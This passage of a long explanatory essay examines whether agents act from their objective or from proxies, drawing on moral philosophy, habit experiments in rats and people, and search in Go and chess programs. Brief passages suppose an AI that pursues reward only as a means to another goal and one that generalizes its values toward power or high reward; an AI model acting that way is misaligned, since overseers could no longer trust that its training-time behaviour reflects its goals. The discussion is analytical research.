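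Variety therefore favours acting from the objective when exceptions are common in total but individually rare. This claim is narrower than the original, but it describes many real jobs. A defence of the essay in the discussion below it relies on a similar point. Some environments are so varied that the heuristics they require would not fit in an agent's memory, so the agent has to produce new ones as it goes. Training would have to build a generator of heuristics, and would aim it at the criterion, because heuristics that served anything else would lower the agent's score.

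Critics in that discussion reply that a generator can be useful without being aimed at any one goal. It can work out how to reach whatever goal the situation suggests, such as winning this game of Go. They quote nostalgebraist's description of human abilities as general tools that people can use for many different goals. A stored rule might even determine when the agent uses the generator. The travelling courier could have the rule "in a strange place, work out how to get back to a familiar kind of place", which requires real reasoning but doesn't mention parcels.

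The critics also point out that an agent can know the criterion without wanting it, as in the earlier case of the robot that learned about its trainer's button. Even an agent that knew the exact code of the reward function might want something else and earn reward only as a means to it. It would get just as much reward in training as an agent that wanted reward for its own sake. Both agents plan from an explicit goal, so variety may well still favour agents that reason about goals, but it gives much less reason to expect a particular goal.

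The courier already has the objective as her own, so the only question is whether it comes to control what she does. On this question the learning view supports the argument, because after enough successful deliveries on closed mornings, the thought of the parcels would have most of the influence on her actions.

However, corrections can stop for reasons other than good performance. The travelling courier might swap shifts so that she works only in cities with a ring road. Her habit then never fails, because she avoids the cities where it would. Critics add that the argument risks being true by definition, since its defenders can blame any surviving proxy on training that wasn't varied enough. The defenders answer that perfect variety is an ideal limit, and that agents approach the criterion as training approaches that limit. Researchers can test this if they measure variety separately from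 its results. But the limit may be too far away to matter. In the critics' illustration, training needs a trillion episodes to remove every proxy, but a capable agent settles on a proxy in the first million and then escapes further correction.

### Value systematization

Even if training doesn't lead an agent to act from the goal itself, the agent's own reflection might. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they recast Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does most for total welfare. Utilitarians start with much the same moral feelings as other people but come to care mainly about welfare, which accounts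 for many of those feelings.

One pressure pushes the agent towards simplicity, while an opposing one, which Ngo calls conservatism, pushes it to keep the values it already has. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and engineers often strengthen this tendency. If developers rewarded an AI system for accurately describing its intentions before it acted, it might also come to favour intentions that it could describe quickly. Conservatism arises because training changes a network in small steps, so its stored values shift slowly, and developers may slow the shift further to keep the system reliable. The balance between the two pressures varies even within one person. For example, people often try to make their moral views consistent but rarely do this with their taste in food.

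An agent reflecting on its old values can settle on the wrong generalization, because those values usually fit more than one. Suppose the courier likes the ring road, hates traffic lights, skips her break when she is behind and enjoys finishing early. A concern for punctual deliveries would explain all four, and so would a wish for a short working day. On most mornings she would act the same way under either. But when the bridge closes, a courier who has settled on punctuality takes the high street, while one who has settled on a short day might leave half the parcels at the depot. If her habits came from a bonus scheme that paid for parcels per hour, the goal that explains them most simply could be to deliver as many parcels per hour as possible.

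Ngo worries about similar mistakes in AI systems. A system that values curiosity, access to tools and resources might come to value power over the world. One that values obedience and appearing trustworthy might come to value high reward. Ngo expects further reflection to move it away from that value, because "high reward" has no clear meaning once training is over.

An agent that can already state its objective is better placed to come to act from it directly. Ngo argues that what counts as simple depends on the concepts an agent already uses, and the courier has thought about punctual delivery every working day. But she has also thought about going home early, so familiarity alone doesn't determine which goal she will come to act from.

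The process can also run in reverse, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an agent values acquiring resources, and further training places it in an environment where money is the only resource. Valuing money then earns as much reward as valuing resources in general, and if money is simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear. Similarly, a courier who drove only on the ring road for long enough could lose her concern for punctuality and keep only her liking for the road.

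A reader who replied to Ngo asked why an agent would give up its old values at all. If it cares about Alice and Bob, it may adopt "help people" as a quick guide for large plans, but it should still check those plans against what happens to Alice and Bob, which makes the general value the proxy. Ngo answers that particular values often fail to settle what to do when they conflict, whereas a general value does. But people do settle such conflicts without a theory, by following the stronger feeling or making an exception. Another reader noted that experts' rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions as their skill improves. Ngo accepts that the idea is very speculative, and the examples from moral philosophy are weak evidence about what capable agents do in general.

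Ngo expects even a fully systematized agent to cache intermediate goals and pursue them by default, as utilitarians usually do, rather than derive each decision from its general value.

### Two levels of thinking

A courier who knows her objective doesn't have to wait for her values to change. When she has no parcels to deliver, she can check whether each of her habits still helps her deliver on time. This answers the objection that thinking takes too long, because she does it when time matters least. Moral philosophers have described in some detail how an agent might divide its thinking this way.

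In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people apply fairly simple principles learned from upbringing and experience. At the critical level, they judge those principles and decide what to do when two of them conflict. Hare considers the intuitive level indispensable, because without it people would be like a driver who has forgotten how to drive and must work out at every moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. But he thinks people can't use intuition to judge their intuitions, since that would be circular.

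In his 1981 book *Moral Thinking*, Hare imagines an "archangel" that could think critically about every case. According to a passage quoted in *Philosophers*, a profile of Hare, it has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. Everyone else needs to know when to switch from following principles to thinking critically. According to *Two-level utilitarianism*, Hare would have people switch when their principles conflict, or when something highly unusual about a case makes them wonder whether the principles fit it. A closed bridge is a modest example of the second kind. But the courier still has to notice that the morning is unusual, and if habit controls what she notices, she may never start thinking critically.

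A principle can keep its emotional force even when critical thinking overrules it. Hare imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage. When the guards ask what is in it, he lies, certain that he should, and still feels guilty. He thinks he would be a morally worse man without that guilt, which comes from a disposition against lying that is worth having. He objects to calling such principles rules of thumb, because a navigator who breaks a rule of thumb feels no discomfort.

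Railton (1984) considers someone who wants to live so as to produce the best overall results. He argues that this objective is a standard for judging acts and leaves open which way of making decisions best meets it. Thinking about a goal can make it harder to achieve. For example, a tennis player obsessed with winning plays better once he learns to care about the game for its own sake. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will lose his nerve.

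The tennis player still wants to win, and would have dropped the new attitude if he had started to play worse. In Railton's general version of this condition, an agent need not act for the sake of the goal each time, but would change how he lives if he thought it incompatible with the goal. On the two-level view, then, agents rely on proxies all day long, but they still use the goal to choose the habits that determine most of their actions.

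Such an agent may even knowingly act against its objective, because the best character available to it sometimes leads it to do so. Railton's example is Juan, who has a commuting marriage and makes an extra trip to see his wife, Linda, when she is low. He knows that donating the fare towards a well in a drought-stricken village would do more good, so the trip is wrong by his own standard. But to be able to stay at home and donate the money, he would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might then become more cynical and do less good over his whole life.

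Juan resembles the courier on her way to the barrier, but Railton's defence of him doesn't extend to her. The defence assumes that Juan couldn't reasonably adopt a better disposition, since he can't be devoted to Linda except when a village needs a well. The courier could easily keep her preference for the ring road and make an exception when the dispatcher reports a closure, so a good audit would change her habit and leave Juan's devotion alone.

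Keeping a proxy on these terms is harder when it is a drive. *The Alienation Objection* distinguishes adopting a heuristic, which changes only an agent's strategy, from adopting a new intrinsic desire, which changes what the agent wants. An agent can drop a strategy as soon as it stops working, but a desire may be useful only because the agent doesn't keep reviewing it. Cocking and Oakley (1995) object to Railton along these lines in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*. They argue that the condition governing his agent's friendships harms them, whatever the agent's motives towards his friends. Railton allows that the happiest people may be those who would refuse to put happiness first. If so, someone who aimed at the happiest life would have a reason to give up that aim, and would then no longer use it to review other desires.

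### The limits of self-audit

Auditing habits also takes time. In the earlier example, in which the bridge closes on one morning in 250, a courier who heeds the dispatcher earns on average 0.032 more per morning than one who never does. If her free time is worth as much as her working time, at 0.5 a minute, she would need about 156 mornings to recoup a ten-minute review that produced this rule, and nearly four working years to recoup an hour-long one. She has hundreds of habits, most of them harmless, and she can't tell which are worth reviewing until she knows something about how well they work. The same review would be well worth the time for an agent that will act on the result millions of times.

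Deciding what to do is also easier than doing it. Hare remarks that he can't just abolish the effects of his upbringing. If the learning view is right, the courier's decision on Sunday doesn't weaken the junction's influence on her, and she may need to practise turning the other way.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent may use the drive itself as a standard in the audit. In the first section's example, being on the ring road was worth 8 to the courier in itself, and the high street was worth 6. If she reviews her habit by imagining each morning and asking which she would prefer, a morning on the closed ring road still scores 8 and the habit passes, whereas counting only punctual parcels would give that morning 0 and the habit would fail. The audit helps only if she can keep the objective separate from everything else she wants, for instance by checking her delivery records instead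 of her feelings.

Hare warns that people under stress easily "cook" their critical thinking to suit themselves, persuading themselves that a convenient lie does a lot of good and hardly any harm. Firm dispositions exist partly to prevent this. Sometimes, then, the stored principle matches the objective more closely than the reasoning meant to correct it. Critics of the two-level position complain that it weakens people's commitment to their principles. If they are right, auditing those principles frequently could remove some of that protection.

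Explicit reasoning can also produce worse results on the task itself. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) compares two bond traders in a section on "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness. One has absorbed the right rules of thumb and tastes for the bond market, and the other reasons explicitly about every trade. Carlsmith expects the first to do better in many cases, although the same tastes would work badly in another market, such as cryptocurrency. The example is hypothetical, but it shows a gap in the argument from variety. Adapting to many environments favours explicit reasoning, but acting quickly in a narrow range of them favours local heuristics. Every real agent has limited resources and experience, so more reasoning from the goal will not always improve its results.

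The trader's tastes are also hard to audit. Hare observes that people know many things they can't put into words, and a trader who can't say why a bond looks wrong can't check the reason against the objective, only her results. Checking results may be enough in a market with thousands of trades, but it won't show how her tastes would do in a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

Values and abilities can also be hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two men who apply for work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys doing the job efficiently. Bob has an excellent reason to work well, but the job horrifies and distracts him, and Fred probably does it better. If the same is true of other agents, one that values the work for its own sake may outperform an equally able one that does it only to serve a further goal. Carlsmith notes exceptions,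 such as spies who serve for years in governments they despise.

### Four questions that divide the views

The four views make different predictions on these questions:

1. When people and animals have time to think, does the goal regain control of what they do?
2. Does more computing power remove an agent's need for proxies, or does a poor model keep them useful however much the agent can compute?
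3. Do language-model agents act against goals that they can state correctly?
4. Does broader training replace local heuristics with reasoning about the objective, or does it only add more heuristics?

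## Does the goal regain control when people and animals have time to think?

If proxies only save effort or make up for a poor model, the goal should regain control when people have time to think, a reason to do so and reliable information, however long they have practised. On the learning view, enough practice can keep the old response in place even then.

Devaluation tests help answer this question because the animal or person has good evidence that an outcome has lost its value and can usually respond at its own pace. But an agent may not use that time to deliberate. Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, for example, an agent deliberates only when its stored values look doubtful, so an animal might act from habit throughout an unhurried test.

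### Rats that kept pressing

*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes two classic experiments. In the first, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then used aversion conditioning to put some rats off the first food and others off the second. When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got any food, those put off the food they had worked for pressed significantly less than the others. Every rat had been put off one food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The rats must have connected pressing with its particular result.

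Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second, which pressed as much as equally trained rats that still liked the food. The rats could press whenever they wanted, so spare time alone didn't restore control by the goal. The learning view predicts this, although an animal that never finds a reason to deliberate would behave in the same way. The rat results are also less secure than they once seemed, because several later rodent studies had trouble replicating them, as Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) note in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*

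Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) tested whether the variety of food explains why rats with two levers for two foods stay flexible despite long training. One group earned each food with its own lever, while another earned one food and got the other for free. Both groups trained extensively and received similar amounts of each food, but only the rats that earned both foods adjusted when a food lost its value.

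Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four. Touching one butterfly on a screen played clips from one cartoon, and touching another played clips from a second cartoon. Half the children saw both butterflies on every trial, and the other half saw only one at a time. After the children had watched about ten clips from each cartoon, the researchers showed them three clips from one cartoon five times each to make them tired of it. Both butterflies then appeared for a minute, but touching them no longer did anything. Children who had trained with both butterflies at once preferred the one that used to play the cartoon they hadn't been made tired of, while the others showed no such preference.

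Both groups of children had a minute to consider the same two butterflies, so lack of time can't explain the difference between them. The difference came from what they had practised, which favours the learning view. However, the children who saw one butterfly at a time may never have learned which one played which cartoon, in which case they lacked information.

### Three days of training in people

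Tricomi et al. (2009) were the first to report the rats' pattern in adult humans. Participants pressed keys to earn two different snacks, each signalled by its own abstract image. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. In the test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing, although nobody was rushing them.

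*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that found no such effect of training. Two used the avoidance task, one with electric shocks and the other with loud noises. In the shock version, 36 people practiced with each signal twice and 38 people practiced with each signal 33 times. The longer training didn't make people more likely to keep responding to the signal for the disconnected wrist. A third experiment tested whether people could stop responding for outcomes that had lost their value, and the last two repeated Tricomi's task. Every group had at least 24 people, which gave each experiment about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of Tricomi's.

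In another avoidance task, *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* found that neither five times as much training nor distraction made people respond more habitually. On the effort view, distracted people should rely more on habit. But the distraction came during training, not during the test, and the researchers suspect that it was too mild.

Pool et al. (2022), who tested people at several sites, and Gera et al. (2023), who used a brain scanner as Tricomi had, also found that longer training made no difference. In both studies, most people in both the one-day and three-day groups kept pressing for the snack they had eaten their fill of, so the results don't show that adults with enough time act from the goal however much they have practised. Pool and Gera concluded that the task produces a habit in most people within a day, which leaves little for further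 training to add.

### Habits or other goals?

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. In Tricomi's procedure, participants received their snacks at the end of the experiment, so someone who was full could still press keys to earn food for later. Others may have stopped eating early to avoid looking greedy, or pressed keys because they were bored. An experimenter would count all of these presses as habits. Similarly, a courier who drives to the closed bridge to have lunch at a café beside it is pursuing a goal, though not the one her dispatcher has in mind.

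The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with money, which people are unlikely to get tired of. They trained 107 students to press one key for diamonds and another for gold bars, which were worth the same amount. 55 of them did two blocks of training in one day, and the other 52 did twelve blocks over three days. The researchers then told the students in a message that one of the two treasures would now cost them money. The students rated how pleasant they found each treasure and returned to the task. They could press at their own pace, but no more treasure appeared.

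Both groups pressed much less for the treasure that now cost them money, and the amount of training made no significant difference to how much they adjusted. Using the same statistical method as Pool and Gera, the researchers classed 71 students as sensitive to the change and 36 as insensitive. Insensitive students made up 44% of the one-day group but 23% of the three-day group. If one day of training had produced habits of maximum strength, longer training should not have made people more flexible. However, the classification was crude. Some students who never pressed for the costly treasure counted as insensitive because they had pressed so little during training that their behaviour could hardly change.

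Students who adjusted less also tended to have a weaker preference for the treasure that still paid (a correlation of 0.32). They had given these ratings before the test, which suggests that some of them had missed or misread the message. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and found that people whose liking for the eaten snack had fallen less, relative to the other snack, also adjusted their pressing less (correlations of 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's). These correlations are modest, so failed devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits, but nobody has shown that it explains all of them. The new study also had no group that worked for snacks, so using money instead of snacks may have changed more than how well people understood the devaluation.

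Wood and colleagues warn that the sceptical reading risks becoming irrefutable if researchers respond to every apparent habit by proposing that some other goal was behind it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues partly avoid this by naming a particular goal, the supposedly devalued reward, and measuring whether people still wanted it. An explanation based on boredom would need a similar check.

Most students in the money experiment acted from the goal when they had clear news and no deadline, even after three days of practice. This fits the effort view, and also the idea that capable agents generally act from their goals. It counts against the learning view only if three days is enough to form a habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* notes that everyday habits develop over weeks or months of spaced practice in familiar surroundings, whereas most experiments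 give people brief training in a few laboratory sessions.

### When there is no time to think

People may form habits in the laboratory but suppress them before they show in behavior. Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, proposed that a familiar signal automatically prepares the old response, but that people usually wait long enough before acting to replace it with a better one. If so, a deadline that forces people to respond sooner should reveal the habit.

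In one experiment, 22 people practised pressing one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols, for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people needed 44 trials on average to master the new rule, about the same as the 40 they needed when they had barely practised the old one. By this measure, four days of practice had not produced a habit.

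Next, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The researchers varied how long people had to prepare by showing the symbol up to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds, people could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key for a swapped symbol, although they had just shown they knew the new rule. With more time, they usually pressed the new key. During the first 0.3 seconds in which an accurate response was possible, they pressed the old key 25 percentage points more often than after minimal practice.

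Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race between two responses. If we ignore guesses and lapses, the probability of pressing the old key at time t is

P(old key at t) = P(T_old < t) × P(T_new > t)

where T_old and T_new are the times at which each response becomes ready. Suppose the old response takes 400 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the new one takes 550 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 100. At 450 milliseconds there is an 84% chance that the old response is ready and an 84% chance that the new one isn't, so the person presses the old key 71% of the time. At 700 milliseconds the figure is only 7%. If further practice cuts the old response's average time to 350 milliseconds, the figure at 450 milliseconds rises to 82%, even though the new response is no slower than before.

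Another 14 people practised for 20 days and 20,000 trials. They pressed the old key more often under time pressure than the four-day group did. In the model, this difference comes mainly from faster preparation of the old response.

The main result supports the effort view, because people knew the right response and usually made it once they had time to prepare it. Two details fit the learning view better. After four days of practice, people still made some old-key errors with 0.9 to 1.2 seconds to prepare, which was rare after minimal practice. The 20-day group also made more of these errors while learning the new rule, when they could take as long as they liked, and needed 76 trials to master it. Their errors were fast, and Hardwick and colleagues suggest that they had kept up the speed that worked well in practice. People may therefore learn through practice not to use the time they have.

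*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a similar pattern in people who switched between two sets of learned behaviours. Longer training biased their responses at about 0.5 to 1 second, but this bias had largely disappeared at 2.5 to 3 seconds.

Knowing which option pays better doesn't stop habit from biasing people's choices when they are rushed. Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, had 100 people press keys in response to targets on a screen, with 0.6 seconds for each press. In half the blocks, the targets followed a repeating twelve-position sequence that the researchers didn't mention. Sometimes two targets appeared, and participants had to choose the one more likely to pay. They had passed an untimed test on which positions paid better, but their choices still leaned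 towards the next key in the sequence. People who had learned the sequence better showed a stronger bias.

The goal still has some influence under such deadlines. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people whose practised sequences sometimes agreed with their explicit goal and sometimes conflicted with it. The researchers found that the habit's influence grew with repetition, but that people held the habit back when it conflicted with the goal and used it when the two agreed.

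A reward can partly make up for a lack of time to think. *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* (2021) describes two experiments in which people had to respond at set moments in tasks where a tempting response conflicted with the correct one. The experiments found evidence that people prepared the correct response faster when a reward was at stake, as the effort view predicts.

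### The same training, two different tests

Time pressure exposed old responses when people had to switch to a different key. Rafei and colleagues asked whether it would also do so in a devaluation test. Their participants played a game in which a character responded to each of four coloured buildings by either phoning it or cycling to it. A correct response earned points and a picture of either faces or a landscape, depending on the building. Participants completed 240 trials a day for six days.

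The researchers then gave 29 people a devaluation test. These participants were told that Sam was bored with one kind of picture, so they should not respond to the two buildings that led to it. Another 28 people took a remapping test, in which two buildings now required the other response. In both tests, people had to respond on the third of three tones, with 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare.

The researchers also calculated a habit index for each test, where 0 means perfect adjustment. In the devaluation test, the index is 1 minus the difference between people's response rates for the wanted and unwanted outcomes. In the remapping test, it is 1 minus the difference between the rate of correct responses to unchanged buildings and the rate of old responses to changed ones. The table shows the results, with changes from the shortest preparation time in percentage points.

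| Preparation time | Responses for unwanted outcome | Devaluation habit index | Old responses after remapping | Remapping habit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 s | baseline | 0.38 | baseline | 0.50 |
| 0.5–0.8 s | +3.8 | 0.32 | −19.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.8–1.1 s | +6.6 | 0.34 | −26.7 | 0.11 |
| 1.1–1.4 s | +5.6 | 0.32 | −27.8 | 0.10 |

The remapping test gave a similar result to Hardwick's. At the shortest preparation times, people were correct about 89% of the time for unchanged buildings but only 64% for changed ones, and more preparation time removed most of the difference.

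In the devaluation test, people responded slightly more often for the unwanted outcome when they had more time. Two participants who did the opposite of what they were told caused much of this increase. Without them, only the 0.8–1.1 second window differed significantly from the shortest one, by 3.4 points. The habit index fell a little with time, as the researchers had expected, but it is an awkward measure because someone who never responded to anything would score 1, the same as someone who ignored the devaluation completely. The index fell because extra time increased responses for the wanted outcome more than for the unwanted one.

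The results differ partly because people can avoid a mistake in the devaluation test by doing nothing. At the shortest preparation times, they withheld about 83% of responses for the unwanted outcome, but also about 22% for the wanted one. In the remapping test, they had to choose between two responses. Rafei and colleagues cite earlier work by Du and Haith, who found much stronger evidence of habits after a day of training when people had to switch responses than when they had to withhold them. Du and Haith found that longer practice made withholding harder only for associations that people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

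Participants also forgot some of what they had learned about which building led to which outcome, matching them correctly 93% of the time at the start but only 79% after six days. The researchers corrected these mistakes before the test, but people who had remembered less still tended to have a higher habit index (the correlation between knowledge and the index was −0.39, excluding the two unusual participants). Someone who has forgotten which building leads to landscapes can't use the news about landscapes, however long they think. The researchers also didn't check whether people had stopped wanting the pictures, which may never have meant much to them.

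The remapping result supports the effort view, but less firmly than Hardwick's result does. There were only two possible responses, so every wrong response to a changed building was also the old response, and some apparent habits may have been guesses. The study also had no minimally trained group for comparison. The devaluation result doesn't clearly favour any of the views, because either forgotten outcomes or caution could have produced it.

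### Harder choices and less reliable plans

If people avoid planning because it takes effort, they should plan less when planning gets harder. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) expected this in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*. In their experiment, 24 adults made two choices in a row to win coloured tokens, whose current values appeared on screen at the start of each round. The second choice had either two or four options. In some blocks, each choice had its usual result 90% of the time, and in others its two possible results were equally likely.

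People planned more when they had four options. They relied on cached values when the results of their choices were unpredictable, especially when they also had more options. The estimates of how much they planned depend partly on a computational model that the researchers selected from 117 versions. But when the task was more complex, people's choices also came closer to an ideal planner's, after adjusting for the number of options.

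These results count against the idea that people plan less whenever planning takes more effort. They are consistent with people weighing effort against benefit, if they believed they had more to gain from choosing well among four options. The effect of unpredictability fits Daw and colleagues' proposal that people trust whichever system's predictions are less uncertain. It also fits the idea that people weigh effort against benefit, because they gain less from planning when even the best choice leads to the desired state only half the time.

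### An experiment that could separate the views

Rafei and colleagues propose testing the same people with both devaluation and remapping, requiring them to withhold a response in some tests and switch responses in others. With a minimally trained group for comparison, this design would help explain why devaluation and remapping tests give different results. Finding out why people keep making an old response would require further controls.

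The comparison suggested earlier could use Hardwick's four-key task. Two groups would be equally skilled, but only one would have practised exceptions. After several weeks of practice, both would learn a new rule and show, without a time limit, that they knew it. In the test, they would have to respond at once on some trials and wait five seconds on others, for either a small or a large reward. The enforced wait is needed because Hardwick's 20-day group often responded quickly even though they had unlimited time to learn the new rule.

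If people keep the old response only to save effort, both groups should almost stop making it after the wait, particularly when the reward is large. If they keep it to make up for a poor model, they should return to it when the experimenters make information about the rule unreliable. If the learning view is right, the group that never practised exceptions should still make the old response more often than the other group after the wait.

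The view that capable agents come to act from the goal needs another test, because people who practised exceptions might have memorised them. The experimenters could introduce a kind of change that neither group has seen, such as making one reward worthless. If varied practice teaches people to act from the goal, the group that practised exceptions should adjust faster to this change too.

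## Does more computing power remove the need for proxies?

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent has no use for a proxy. If they are right, proxies should help less as agents become less limited, and the courier should gain less from her preference for familiar roads as she gets better at planning.

Their first foraging experiment suggests that proxies don't become steadily less useful as computing power grows. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward, so the proxy was no more useful to it than to a bird that could plan far enough to find every meal. The proxy helped most at planning depths in between, so a very limited agent may gain more from a proxy once it has a little more computing power.

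The bird's maze was also tiny. Few real tasks are small enough to plan to the end, and people often use faster computers to take on harder tasks. They also use the extra computing power for training, which improves the cached values that planning relies on.

### What ten times the computing power buys

Suppose a program chooses the courier's next stop. It considers ten plausible stops at each step, plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and uses a cached value for the rest of the round. If it relied on cached values alone, its average loss from mistakes would be 2. Each step of planning removes a tenth of the remaining loss, so a plan of k steps leaves a loss of 2 × 0.9ᵏ. A four-step plan requires checking 10,000 sequences, which takes six seconds. As before, that delay loses the courier 0.05. Each extra step multiplies the planning time by ten. The table adds the loss from the delay to the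 loss from mistakes.

| Steps planned | Original computer | Ten times faster | Ten times faster, better cached values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.37 |
| 4 | **1.36** | 1.32 | **0.33** |
| 5 | 1.68 | **1.23** | 0.35 |
| 6 | 6.06 | 1.56 | 0.77 |

On the faster computer, the best plan is one step longer and the total loss is about 10% lower. Of the remaining loss of 1.23, 1.18 comes from errors in the cached values. To reduce the loss from those errors to a hundredth of its starting level, the program would have to plan 44 steps ahead, and each extra step would require a computer about ten times faster.

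The last column assumes that training has also made the cached values four times as accurate, so relying on them alone would mean a loss of 0.5. The best planning depth is again four. Better cached values offset the advantage that faster computing gives to longer plans, so an agent can improve greatly at a task without relying any less on cached values. The example assumes a long round. If only five stops were left, the faster computer could plan to the end and would need no cached values.

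### How search produces better stored answers

In games, planning and stored answers have improved together because programs learn from their own searches. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at what to play, and an estimate of how likely the current player is to win.

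Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each position within a simulation, it picks the move with the highest

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through that move, P is the network's initial estimate for the move, and N counts how often simulations have tried it. The factor c sets the weight of the second term, which steers early simulations towards moves with a high P and shrinks as simulations accumulate. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there. After the simulations, the program chooses its real move with probabilities π, which are higher for moves it tried more often.

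After the game, training changes the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (The full formula also penalises large parameters.) The network's first guesses thus move towards the conclusions of the search, and its values towards the results of real games. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it works well and spends 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations on it. If the program plays moves in proportion to these counts, the training target for that move is 75%. The improved network will suggest the move at once in similar positions, and the next search can start from there.

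*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that search finds strong moves for one position but, unlike a network, cannot generalise to others. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes a similar method, expert iteration, in which the quality of the search sets an upper bound on each new network, and the network's ability to imitate the search determines how close it gets. More planning therefore improves the stored answers, which in turn make the next search stronger.

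AlphaGo Zero's stored values estimate how likely it is to win. Because winning is also what its designers want, these values don't compete with the true objective as a drive would. If the designers had also rewarded the program for capturing stones, it would have searched for captures too, and longer searches would have found more of them.

### Playing with and without search

Better stored answers did not make planning unnecessary for AlphaGo Zero. Without search, its trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055. That made it almost as strong as an earlier AlphaGo that did search, which rated 3,144 and had beaten the European champion. With search, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

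Chess programs show a similar pattern. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas. AlphaZero's value network was rated 1,992 alone and 2,470 with search, while Leela's was rated 2,418 alone and 2,858 with search. Leela's stored answers were 426 points better without search, yet search still added 440 points, compared with 478 for AlphaZero. The two programs differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

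Ruoss and colleagues also tested how much of a search program's skill a network could store. They used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million games, then trained a network to predict the roughly 15 billion evaluations. Playing without search, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. But in a tournament between programs, it was rated 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data.

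The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It had learned to rate every certain win at 100%, so it couldn't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. It sometimes switched from one winning plan to another and could end up with a draw. Its estimate of the chance of winning was an excellent guide until the win was certain, but after that it no longer showed which move made progress. To address this, the researchers had Stockfish choose among the best moves in such positions.

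Stored answers have since become stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level from its first guesses alone. The network won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2,100. But according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), the strongest chess engine at the time was Stockfish 17, which still combined search with a learned evaluation.

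### Exchanging training for search

Developers can use extra computing power to train a program for longer or to let it search more at each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, examining about 20 positions before each move instead of 300. More training can replace search only until the program is examining a single position.

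Jones had expected search to take much less computing power than training, because search only has to improve the answer for one position, while training has to improve the answers for all of them. But developers train once and can use the result in every later game, so a program that plays often enough is better off with more training.

Harder tasks quickly use up the extra power. Each time the Hex board grew by one row and column, perfect play needed about seven times as much training, so ten times the computing power was enough for a board only one size larger. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength also grows predictably with training in Connect Four and Pentago, but the rate at which training can be traded for search comes only from Hex.

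Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, found that planning can matter mostly during training. They studied MuZero, a later program that learns its own model of what follows from each action, on eight tasks that included video games, simulated robots and small-board Go. They scored an untrained program as 0% and the full program as 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. A version that searched fully, but only during training, reached 90.3%, so search after training added less than 10 points. It made a large difference only in Go and in swinging up a two-part arm. They suggest that many popular test tasks may not require much reasoning.

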